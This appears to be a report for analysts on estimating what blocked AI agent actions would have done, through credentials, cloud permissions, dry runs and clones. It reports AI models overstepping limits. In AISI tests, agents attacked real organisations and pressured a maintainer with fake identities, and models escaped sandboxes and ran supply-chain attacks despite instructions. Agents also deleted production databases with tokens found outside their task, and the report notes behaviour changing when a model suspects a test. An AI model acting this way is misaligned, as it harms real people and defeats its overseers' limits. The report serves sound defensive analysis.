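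OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident in tests by the same firm. A fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website and used credentials it found. When OpenAI published its account in early August, Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was still running. Test designers can avoid such coincidences by using endings such as `.test` and `.example`, which internet standards reserve so that no organisation can register them. If an invented company's address has an ordinary ending such as `.com`, an analyst should assume that it may be real until somebody has looked it up.

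By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knew that its test was online but misjudged what the agents would do with that access. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two simulated networks. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

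In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The action was blocked because the maintainer refused. Otherwise, the code would have entered a project that the public uses. Whether it then reached anyone's machine would have depended on later steps, such as further reviews and the date of the next release. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though some had limited effects. It adds that several cases narrowly avoided harm because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

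GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions did not reach as far. According to OpenAI, what the model did included registering accounts with real outside providers and making a server in its test environment, with attack code on it, reachable from the public internet. The setup didn't work, and there is no evidence any outside system contacted the server. An analyst would record that these actions reached real services and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody.

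AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world. Its technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) on his weblog, describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". To establish this, AISI needed records of where the messages and code went, but did not need to know what the agents believed.

A sandbox can also lose its isolation during a test. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. If a gate stops an action aimed at the sandbox's boundary, the analyst has to treat whatever lies beyond that boundary as the target.

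### When the target really was simulated

On 28 September, AISI published a result showing similar behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and that the model touched no live systems. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were again off. Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

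Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, much as the agent in July had done, and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

One view is that if a gate had stopped one of these attacks at the last step, the attack would have done nothing anyway, since the developers were simulated and the code had nowhere to go. This follows from the rule of removing only the stopping control, which leaves the simulation in place. An analyst who imagined a real target would also find it hard to decide how large to make it, because the project could have ten users or ten million. An organisation that counted simulated damage would have to record a disaster every time a security test succeeded. There would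 also be nobody to warn, whereas after the July incident AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties.

People who hold the opposing view grade what the model would have done to a real target, because the operator chose to make the target fake and the model may not have known. The same model, or one very like it, will later work for customers with real credentials. An analyst who writes "nothing" gives an agent that tried to poison a software project the same record as one that mistyped a filename. People who hold this view can also point out that the operators in the Anthropic case were confident that their targets were fake.

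Each view measures something different. Real reach is what the action would have affected in the world as it stood. Simulated reach is what it would have affected if the target had been the thing it stood in for. Three stopped actions show how the two can come apart:

| Stopped action | Real reach | Simulated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a malicious package to an imitation registry on a closed network | None | Everyone who would have installed it from a real registry |
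| Publishing the same package to the real registry, from a sandbox that the operator wrongly believes is closed | Everyone who installs it before the registry removes it (15 systems, in Mythos 5's case) | Not applicable, because the registry was real |
| Deleting a test copy that the agent takes for the customer database | A copy that a script rebuilds overnight | The live customer records |

Real reach and simulated reach should be recorded separately because they support different decisions and change for different reasons. Real reach determines whether anybody needs to be warned or compensated, while simulated reach bears on whether to give that model access to live systems. Disconnecting a sandbox from the internet can reduce an upload's real reach to zero without changing its simulated reach. Combining the two into one figure would make it useless for both decisions. If the third action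 in the table scored 0 for real reach and 40,000 records for simulated reach, an average of 20,000 would describe neither the test copy nor the customer database.

Simulated reach is also much harder to establish, because it assumes that the model would have acted the same way against a real target. AISI names this as the main limit of its Astra result, since the model may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. Anthropic has evidence on both sides. When it rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which might mean that they would have held back on the real internet. But when researchers edited the original Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that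 the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent's remark that "this is a simulation" should therefore lower, but not eliminate, an analyst's confidence in the simulated reach.

The choice of scenario also affects how a model behaves in simulation. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's system card, a safety document that accompanies the model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But in AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because everyday programming and a security exercise put different pressures on a model. So any estimate of a stopped action's reach in simulation should include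 a description of the task that produced it.

The other assumption is that a real target would have responded as the simulated one did. AISI's Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, shows how many conditions this can involve. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The internet was off, so the real reach was nil. As for the simulated reach, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what set the range apart from a real company:

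- Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, although automated protection was running on the machines.
- AISI had turned off some of Windows's built-in protections, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover older systems.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems at the start that AISI had meant to keep from them.

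A deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. If a gate had stopped a command in this range, an analyst could say the command would have given the agent control of a network like Zero Energy, but would need evidence about a bank to say the same of the bank's network.

An analyst also needs evidence to record real reach as "none". A closed network stops an agent from sending anything out, but there may be real information inside. In April 2026, AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in a sandbox, worked out the organisation's name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Isolation can be known or assumed, like barriers in the European aviation scheme. It is known if somebody has tried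 to connect to the outside from within the sandbox and failed, or has checked the traffic records for the run. It is only assumed if the evidence is a line in the prompt or a supplier's description, which was all that Anthropic had for the six runs that reached real companies. If isolation is only assumed, the analyst should record the real reach as unknown until somebody has tested the connection.

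## What did the agent's credentials allow?

An analyst may know which system a command targeted without knowing whether that system would have accepted it. That depends on the credential's effective permission, which is what all the applicable rules together let it do. This can differ greatly from what the credential's owner intended. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production database with a token that the founder had created for managing web domains. Because no gate stopped that call, we can compare what an analyst would have predicted with what happened.

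### Which credential the call would have used

The text of a command often doesn't show whose access it would have used. `dropdb customers` doesn't specify a user, so PostgreSQL takes the name from the variable `PGUSER` or, failing that, from the operating system account running the session, and it may read the password from a file in the home directory. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) command-line tool checks several places for credentials in a fixed order, and an access key in the session's environment variables takes precedence over the role an administrator assigned to the machine. An agent on a server with a read-only role may therefore be acting with a developer's administrator key.

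| Where the credential came from | Where to look for it | What analysts tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An account made for the agent | The provider's list of accounts and roles | Somebody widened its rights to get past an error and never narrowed them |
| The developer who runs the agent | The session's environment variables and saved logins | It carries the developer's rights on every other project too |
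| A file the agent read | The transcript, just before the blocked call | Nobody working on the task may know what it can do |

The credential must also have been valid when the gate stopped the call. AWS role sessions last an hour by default, so a key issued in the morning may have expired by noon. An identity query is a safe test because it changes nothing. AWS returns the account and role behind a key, whatever rights the key has. Railway, the cloud host that PocketOS used, has a query that returns the name and email address of a token's owner. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation page, that query doesn't work with tokens restricted to one workspace or project, so if it succeeds, the token is valid and has broader access.

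With the owner's consent, the analyst can test the agent's credentials the day after the block, but a success is more informative than a failure. If a key created in March works on Tuesday, it almost certainly worked on Monday, when the gate stopped the call. If it fails, an administrator may have revoked it because of the block, and the analyst needs the provider's records to find out when it was revoked.

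### How a cloud provider combines its rules

AWS refuses every request by default, except those of an account's root user. A request needs an explicit allow, and one explicit deny in any applicable rule overrides every allow. AWS (2025) documents the order in which its software checks a request within a single account:

1. It searches all the applicable rules for a deny that matches the request. One match ends the check.
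2. It checks the limits set by the customer's organisation. Resource control policies limit what anyone may do to an account's resources, and service control policies limit what the account's own users and roles may do.
3. It checks any policy on the resource itself, such as a storage bucket. In some cases that policy can grant access on its own.
4. It checks the policies on the user or role making the request.
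5. It checks any permissions boundary, which is a ceiling on one user or role, and any session policy, which is a ceiling on one login.

Where an organisation's limit, a boundary or a session policy exists and doesn't allow the action, the request fails even though no rule forbids it. AWS calls this an implicit deny. For a role acting on a resource that has no policy of its own, the rules in AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* come down to this:

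effective permission = (role's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation's limits) − explicit denies

A missing permissions boundary or session policy imposes no limit. If the resource has a policy and is in the same account as the role, AWS takes the union of the permissions in that policy and the role's, so a role that seems to lack a permission may still have it.

Suppose a company has a test account and a production account. Both have the same role, `storage-cleanup`, whose policy allows it to delete any object from any bucket. A service control policy set by the company's central administrators denies object deletion in the production account. An agent using the production role tries to delete 30,000 invoices, and a gate stops it.

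The same command would have worked in the test account, because AWS would have found no deny, the organisation's default policy allows everything, the role's policy allows deletion, and there is no boundary or session policy. In production, AWS would have found the organisation's deny in the first step and refused the command. The credible outcome is an error message, with all 30,000 invoices intact. An analyst who read only the role's policy would have reported them all lost.

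Small changes to the arrangement reverse that answer:

| What is different | What would have happened to the invoices |
|---|---|
| The agent used the test account's role, and the production bucket's own policy lets that role delete | Gone, because a service control policy binds only the users and roles of the account it covers |
| The organisation's deny makes an exception for roles whose names begin with `storage-` | Gone |
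| The role can also write, and the agent's command replaced each invoice with an empty file | Overwritten, because the rule covers deletion only |
| The organisation used a resource control policy for its deny | Intact, whichever account the role belongs to |

The people who run the production account may not be able to see a policy that would have blocked the agent's request. AWS tells them to ask their organisation's administrator whether such a policy is blocking a request. An analyst who doesn't ask can overstate the harm by all 30,000 invoices.

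### When an agent acts on behalf of a person

Many agents reach email, calendars and staff directories through an app that a person has signed in to. This is called delegated access. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* defines the app's effective permission as the "least privileged intersection" of what the app has been granted and what the signed-in user may do.

One of Microsoft's permissions, `User.ReadWrite.All`, nominally covers every profile in a company. Suppose a sales assistant signs in to an app with that permission and asks its agent to correct a phone number. The agent tries to rewrite 600 profiles, and a gate stops it. The directory would have rejected nearly all of those changes, because an ordinary employee can't edit colleagues' profiles. If a directory administrator had signed in instead, all 600 would have gone through. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions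 strategy* makes the same point about an app with permission to update everyone's profile.

Microsoft distinguishes delegated access from app-only access, in which the app acts under its own identity. With app-only access, no user's rights limit what the app can do, so the agent could have rewritten all 600 profiles no matter who typed the request. The permission can have the same name in both cases, so the analyst needs to know which kind of token the app held and, if access was delegated, who had signed in.

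The rules for combining rights differ between providers. Railway treats the access an app requests as a maximum, so an app that requests administrator rights gets only a member's rights if the user is a member. But when one person has several grants to the same project, Railway applies the highest. An analyst used to AWS, where a single deny overrides any allow, might find one limited grant and stop before finding a higher one.

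### What policy simulators and access logs leave out

Working through the rules by hand is slow, but AWS's IAM policy simulator can do much of it. According to AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator*, the analyst picks a role, an action and a resource, and the simulator returns "allowed" or "denied", often along with the policy that determined the result. It sends no real request, so testing a deletion is safe.

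The simulator can also rerun a request with one policy left out. In an example from AWS's *How to simulate policies*, a permissions boundary doesn't allow a user to delete roles. If the analyst excludes the boundary, adds a policy that allows the deletion, and the result changes to "allowed", the boundary was the only control in the way. For a blocked action, this directly shows which controls remain, but only those that are permission rules.

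The IAM Policy Simulator can wrongly report a request as allowed or as denied. It applies an organisation's policies only if the analyst includes them. Akaike (2026), in *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*, tested a role that could read a bucket. The simulator reported the read as allowed until Akaike switched on the organisation's policies, and then reported "Denied by AWS Organizations". The simulator doesn't support resource control policies. Its web version also treats a bucket in another account as if it were in the same account, so it may report a request as allowed when the other account would refuse it.

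Akaike avoided that last error by using the programming interface and supplying the other account's number and bucket policy. Two roles had identical policies, but the bucket policy allowed access to only one of them, and the simulator then returned the correct result for each.

False denials are more dangerous for this purpose, because an analyst may read one as proof that the action was harmless. Some rules depend on facts about the request, such as the region or whether the user confirmed the login with a second device. If the analyst leaves out such a value, the programming interface still runs the simulation and returns an implicit deny, which may be due only to the missing value. It lists the missing values, except those mentioned only in an organisation's rules, which AWS withholds for security reasons.

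The simulator also starts from the policies attached today, and somebody may have tightened them after the block. The analyst can avoid this by pasting in the policies as they stood at the time. But the simulator gets no response from the service itself, so no setting can show whether the bucket existed, held anything, or had protections of its own.

Access logs record what a credential has done before. If the same role deleted objects from the same bucket last week, and nobody has changed the rules since, the blocked deletion would very probably have gone through too. If the role was refused last week, the blocked deletion would very probably have been refused as well. A lack of entries is weak evidence, partly because the log may not cover deletions of individual objects. AWS's log service, CloudTrail, records the creation, change and deletion of whole resources by default, according to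 AWS's security guidance page *WKLD.07*, but it doesn't record reads or writes of individual objects. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists deleting a stored object among the operations that default logging omits, and AWS's *Logging data events* adds that recording them costs extra. A log with no object deletions may therefore only mean that the company never paid to record them.

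Logs don't record unused rights either. If staff have only used a token to change domains, its log will show only domain changes, even if the token could have deleted every database in the account. A log that keeps only status codes can also make a refusal look like proof of access. When Railway refuses a request because the token lacks the right, it still returns status 200, the web's code for success, and puts the refusal in the response body.

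### Limits on the resource itself

A deletion request can fail even when the credential permits it, because of a setting on the resource. AWS's managed database service won't delete a database server while deletion protection is on. If the blocked action was a single request to delete a protected server, it would have failed. But if the credential also permitted changes to the server's settings, the agent could have turned the protection off first, so the analyst should record whether the credential allowed that change.

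Deletion protection also applies only to the operations it was designed to block. On the same AWS service, it stops requests to delete the server but not commands sent to the database program running there, so `dropdb customers` would still delete the customer database.

For payments, the corresponding limit is a spending cap, and its effect depends on how much was left. Suppose a gate stops an agent from placing a $450 order on a company card with a monthly limit of $2,000. If staff had already spent $1,700 that month, the card issuer would have declined the order, but it would have accepted the same order on the first of the month. A limit of $500 per purchase would have allowed the order and nine more like it on any day. Cloud budgets at AWS and Google don't stop spending by default, and only send a warning when it passes a threshold.

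### Credentials that open further credentials

Some blocked actions matter even though they would have changed nothing, because they would have given the agent another credential. To find out how much access the agent could have gained, the analyst lists every secret the original credential could have read and every role it could have assumed, checks whether each is valid and what its effective permissions are, and repeats this for each one that works until the list stops growing.

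Suppose a reporting agent can only read files, but one of them is a settings file containing a key that can publish to the company's live website. The agent could then change what customers see in two steps, by reading the key and using it to publish. If a gate stopped the agent from opening the settings file, the blocked action would have directly disclosed a working key to the agent and to every log that stores its tool results. The analyst needs separate evidence about the agent's behaviour to judge whether it would have published anything, and shouldn't include a defaced website in the outcome just because the key made one possible.

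A right to change permissions needs the same treatment. If the `storage-cleanup` role could edit its own policies, it could give itself almost any right in the production account, so the organisation's limits would be a better guide to its reach than its current policies. It still couldn't have deleted the invoices itself, because the organisation's service control policy blocks that and nobody inside the account can edit that policy.

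### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment on Friday 24 April 2026 when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Crane says the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which a service at Railway keeps its data. He described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

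The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the volume that held the production database. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. Crane found that the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them on the same volume, and that his most recent usable copy was three months old.

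On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had made the token only to add and remove custom domains, and writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees about the token's reach and says it had account scope, the widest that Railway offers. Abdelwahab says that a suitable narrower scope existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make clear which one to pick.

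Crane overstates the problem when he calls every Railway token "effectively root". In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment, and it warned users not to share account tokens with anyone. His complaint that tokens can't be limited by operation is better supported, since none of the types in that document is restricted to domain changes. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of production. But managing production's domains takes a token that works in production, and nothing in the document suggests that such a token couldn't have deleted the volume there.

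Suppose a gate in Cursor had stopped the request, and an analyst had to say what it would have done. The request contained a clue that Railway wouldn't have refused it, despite the token's label, "for domains". It carried the token in a header that Railway uses for account and workspace tokens, while project tokens need a different one. So if the token worked at all in that request, it wasn't a narrow project token. The query for the owner's name and email address would then have shown that it was an account token, which, according to the documentation, can reach all of the owner's resources.

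The analyst would next have had to work out whether a deleted volume could be recovered, which, according to Railway's own material, depended on how it was deleted. A volume deleted in the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab had described the software behind that delay in an earlier post. The API had no such delay. On 13 April, another customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same request and asked for help (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied, quoting the documentation, that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway also listed, among the known limits of its backups, that wiping a volume deletes all of that volume's backups.

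| What the analyst relied on | Prediction for the stopped request |
|---|---|
| The token's purpose | Railway refuses, and nothing happens |
| The token's type and the dashboard's behaviour | The database goes offline, and staff restore it within 48 hours |
| The token's type and the documentation for the programming interface | The database and its backups are gone at once, with three months of records lost for good |
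| What happened when nobody stopped it | The database went at once, three months of records were missing over a weekend, and Railway then recovered the data |

The label gives the worst prediction, because it implies that the request would only have returned an error. The documentation is wrong only in describing the deletion as permanent. According to Abdelwahab, the request had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copies the engineers restored from. A customer couldn't have known any of this in advance, and Crane, who asked, still had no answer on recovery more than 30 hours after the deletion. An analyst writing on that Saturday could have established that the token worked and that the deletion was immediate, and should have recorded the chance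 of recovery as unknown.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Railway has since changed its API so that all deletions wait 48 hours, and it delays the deletion of backups too, so the same request would have a less severe credible outcome today.

Press reports disagree about whether the data was fully recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says it was restored "apparently in full", and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* also reports the recovery. Techzine writes that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records the loss of all backups and "significant data loss", but no recovery. The less favorable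 accounts most likely rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the data was restored. Both companies now agree that it was restored, but neither has published a check of the restored records against the bookings that customers re-entered by hand.

The "30-hour outage" in the OECD entry and in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* probably comes from Crane's post, where 30 hours is how long he had been waiting for an answer about recovery. By the time he finished writing, his customers were working again from the old backup. The command that deleted the volume was authenticated, and the problem was the token it used. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the command "unauthenticated", which an analyst who took the word literally would read as meaning that anyone on the internet could have deleted the volume.

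### Amazon's Kiro

Another disputed case also involves a role that could do more than people thought. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the system was down for 13 hours, the agents had the permissions of a human operator, and AWS didn't yet require a second person to approve such changes. The newspaper counted at least two outages, one of which involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

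Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or person working by hand could have run into the same misconfigured role. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second event "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also objects to the word "outage".

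An incident affecting one reporting tool in one region can last thirteen hours and still be "extremely limited". The two sides also disagree less about the credential than the headlines suggest. In *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the Financial Times quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The sides still dispute whether to blame the agent or the access controls, and whether there was a second event.

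If a gate had stopped Kiro's command, the analyst would not have needed to decide who was to blame, because AWS checks a role's permissions the same way whoever is using it. The expected permissions would have been as misleading as the label on Crane's token, because Amazon says the real ones were broader. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that would have counted as a remaining control only if the engineer's session still required it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so an analyst should count it for a command stopped today but not for one stopped in December.

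Amazon's statement doesn't include the role's policies, so outsiders can't tell what "misconfigured" means. The role's own policy may have allowed too much, the organisation may have lacked a deny rule that people assumed it had, or the engineer may have been using the wrong role. Whether the next command from the same session would be allowed depends on which of these happened.

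## Would the command have run?

A credential that permits a command does not guarantee that the command works. An agent can have every right it needs over a database and still misspell the database's name. Apart from permission denials, there are six common kinds of failure:

| Reason for failure | Example | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong syntax | `DELETE orders WHERE year < 2020`, without the word FROM | Microsoft's SQL Server accepts this, but PostgreSQL returns a syntax error |
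| Invented or misspelled target | `dropdb custmers` | Whether the server has a database of that name |
| Missing program | `dropdb customers` on a machine without PostgreSQL's tools | What somebody had installed there |
| Closed network route | An upload from a sandbox that can reach only a software registry | The sandbox's list of permitted addresses |
| Database constraint or lock | Deleting a customer while order records still refer to that customer | Whether the designer told the database to refuse, or to delete the orders too |
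| Unanswered prompt | `terraform destroy`, which removes cloud resources once somebody types "yes" | Whether the command included the flag that skips the question |

In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks with real calendars, mail and files. Of the shell commands that failed, 53.3% contained an error in the command or script, and 27.3% referred to a file or other resource that did not exist. Missing resources accounted for 59.5% of failed file operations. These figures cover only failed calls, so they don't show how likely a given command is to fail, but they suggest first checking the command's text and whether its target exists.

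A command can do harm even if part of it fails. For example, `cd /data/old-uploads; rm -rf *` moves to a folder and deletes everything in it. If the folder doesn't exist, the first half fails, but the semicolon lets the second half run anyway, in the agent's current folder. If the agent had written `&&` instead of the semicolon, the shell would have skipped the deletion.

A command that times out can still take effect. The tool description in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) limits each shell command to 120 seconds, which the agent can raise to 600, and the surrounding program kills anything that takes longer. But PostgreSQL normally keeps executing a statement after the program that sent it has died. A deletion that waits three minutes for another user's lock could therefore be logged as a timeout and still go through.

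A command can also lose a safeguard when no one is at the keyboard. For example, `rm` prompts before deleting a write-protected file only if its input comes from a terminal. Many agents run commands without a terminal, so `rm` deletes the file without prompting.

### Earlier calls in the same session

The easiest evidence to get is in the transcript. Suppose that three minutes before a gate stopped `dropdb customers`, the agent had run a query with `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, and received some rows. If the session's settings hadn't changed in between, the server was running and reachable, and it accepted the credential. `dropdb` was probably installed too, since it usually comes in the same package as `psql`.

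The query doesn't show that the account could delete the database, because reading rows requires fewer rights. The analyst should compare the program, server, credential, operation and target of the two calls, and treat only the features they share as established. An earlier successful `dropdb customers_test` would be better evidence, but each database has its own owner, so the analyst would still need to check ownership.

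Earlier failures are also useful if the analyst reads the error itself rather than the agent's interpretation of it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to use `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights, and got the error "sudo: not found" each time. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, but the program wasn't installed. If a gate had blocked its next `sudo` command, the analyst could have confidently predicted that the `sudo` part would have failed. Several of the agent's commands also created a folder before calling `sudo`, and that part would still have run.

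### Dry runs

A dry run is a mode in which a program checks a command and reports what it would do without doing it. The analyst takes the exact command from the log, recreates the agent's working directory, account and settings, adds the dry-run flag, and reads the output. The difficulty is that programs mean different things by "dry run":

| Dry run | What it checks | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
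| `aws s3 rm --recursive --dryrun` (deletes stored files) | Which files match | Whether AWS would permit the deletions |
| `aws ec2 terminate-instances --dry-run` (deletes rented servers) | Whether the caller has the right to do it | Everything that happens after the permission check |
| `git push --dry-run` (publishes code) | Whether the server answers, and which branches would change | The server's own rules, such as a ban on pushing to the main branch |
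| `kubectl apply --dry-run=client` (changes a cluster) | Whether the request is well formed | The cluster's policies, which `--dry-run=server` does apply |

Two of these dry runs are from AWS, but only one checks whether the caller has permission. For the 30,000 invoices that an organisation-wide rule protected, `aws s3 rm --dryrun` would have listed every invoice as a file to delete, because it never sends a deletion request for AWS to refuse. The dry run for rented servers does check permission, but it returns an error either way. If the caller has the necessary permission, the error code is `DryRunOperation`, so an analyst who sees only "error" will wrongly conclude that AWS would have refused the command.

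This kind of listing is good evidence of how much a command would have affected, but weak evidence that it would have succeeded. It also shows the files present on the day of the test, which may differ from those present when the command was blocked.

Some dry runs still have effects. `make -n` prints the steps of a software build instead of running them, but it still executes any line that begins with a plus sign. A dry-run flag also applies only to the program that receives it, so in `clear-cache; aws s3 rm ... --dryrun`, `clear-cache` runs for real.

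`dropdb` has no dry-run mode, so the running example needs a different test.

### Infrastructure plans

Terraform is a program that creates and changes cloud resources to match a set of text files. Its `plan` command works like an elaborate dry run:

1. It reads the text files, which describe the resources that should exist.
2. It reads its own record of the resources it manages, and asks the cloud provider for their current condition.
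3. It lists what it would create, change, replace or destroy to make the two agree.

The analyst needs the files as the agent left them, including edits not saved to the shared repository. Switching on disk encryption for an existing database server, for example, may be a one-word edit, but the plan can show that Terraform would destroy the server and build an empty one. The analyst could not tell this from the edit or the command `terraform apply` alone.

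A Terraform plan can overstate the harm because it doesn't attempt the deletions. AWS refuses to delete a storage bucket that still contains files, or a database server under deletion protection. The plan may list both as "to be destroyed", and the error appears only when Terraform tries to delete them.

A plan can also understate the harm, since it covers only the resources that Terraform manages, not the applications that depend on them. If `apply` fails halfway through, Terraform doesn't reverse the steps it has completed. If one of ten planned deletions would have failed, the credible outcome may be a partial loss, and the analyst has to work out which deletions would have run before or alongside it.

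### Rolled-back transactions

A database transaction groups statements so that either all of them take effect or none do. An analyst can use this to run a blocked statement, see the result, and cancel it. In PostgreSQL, a test of a blocked deletion looks like this:

```
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2023-01-01';
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
ROLLBACK;
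```

The first line opens the transaction, and the second makes the test give up if it has to wait more than two seconds for a lock. The third runs the deletion and returns either an error or the number of rows deleted. The fourth checks constraints immediately, because designers can postpone some of them until the end of a transaction. A cancelled transaction never reaches that point, so without this line a deletion that PostgreSQL would have rejected can look successful. The last line restores the rows.

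If the analyst connects with the agent's account, this checks syntax, target, permission and constraints all at once, which no dry run in the table above does. But it can mislead in several ways, and on a live system it can cause damage:

- PostgreSQL refuses to delete a whole database inside a transaction. Testing `dropdb customers` this way produces an error that is about the test and would not have occurred in the real command.
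- In MySQL, another widely used database program, deleting a table takes effect at once and ends the transaction. The rollback does nothing, so the test itself destroys the table.
- A rollback doesn't reset the counters that hand out record numbers, so testing an insertion can leave a gap in a company's invoice numbers.
- A deletion can trigger code that contacts an outside system, for example to send a cancellation email. The rollback restores the rows but can't recall the email.
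- Until the rollback, the test holds locks on the rows, and customers who try to change those records have to wait.

### Running the command in a clone

A clone is a separate copy of the target on which the analyst can run the blocked command. For `dropdb customers`, the analyst restores the last backup or disk snapshot taken before the block onto an isolated machine, recreates the agent's account with the rights it had at the time, runs the command, and looks at what remains. The machine must be isolated because a copied configuration may contain working credentials for the live mail server or payment provider.

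The clone would show whether the agent's account could have deleted the database, but not whether other clients would have prevented the deletion, because nobody else is using a clone. In the running example, there was an estimated 70% chance that they would have, so an analyst who relied on the clone alone would report a deletion that probably wouldn't have happened. If the company keeps the live server's connection records for the minute of the block, those can show whether other clients would have prevented it. A clone can also mislead about time, because a deletion that takes five seconds on a small copy might have run past the agent's time limit on the original.

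Whether a blocked call would have worked can also depend on the calls before it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent in the Middle*, tested an online shop with a flaw that let customers claim a refund without returning the goods. The attacker asked the agent only to submit the status update that triggers the refund. The agent first looked up the order and started a return, and the shop paid the refund. When Yang and colleagues replayed only the submission, there was no refund. An analyst who tests a blocked call by itself could therefore wrongly conclude that it would have failed. The clone should start from the state just before the block, or the analyst should replay the earlier calls first.

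### Alert verification in network security

Security teams had the same problem with attacks long before AI agents. An intrusion detection system watches a network and raises an alert when it sees something that looks like an attack, whether or not the attack could have worked. Kruegel and Robertson (2004), in *Alert Verification*, sorted alerts into three types: attacks that succeeded, real attacks that failed, and harmless events that the system mistook for attacks. In their example of a failed attack, the Code Red worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, reaches a machine that runs Linux. The alert is correct, but the worm can't harm that machine. A Microsoft server with the flaw repaired is also safe, but you can't tell that without knowing which updates it has.

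Alert verification is the process of finding out whether an attack succeeded. One method compares what the attack requires with how the target is configured. Another looks for traces that a successful attack leaves behind, such as a file that a worm is known to create. Of these, only the first works for a blocked action, because an action that never ran leaves no traces.

Using configuration data collected before the alert doesn't disturb the network, but the data goes out of date when somebody installs a new service. Checks made after the alert give current data, but they may themselves cause trouble. A longer version of the work by Kruegel, Robertson and Vigna (2004), *Using Alert Verification to Identify Successful Intrusion Attempts*, notes that the most reliable check is to exploit the flaw, which can crash the service. An attacker could set off alerts on purpose to make the verification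 system crash the service.

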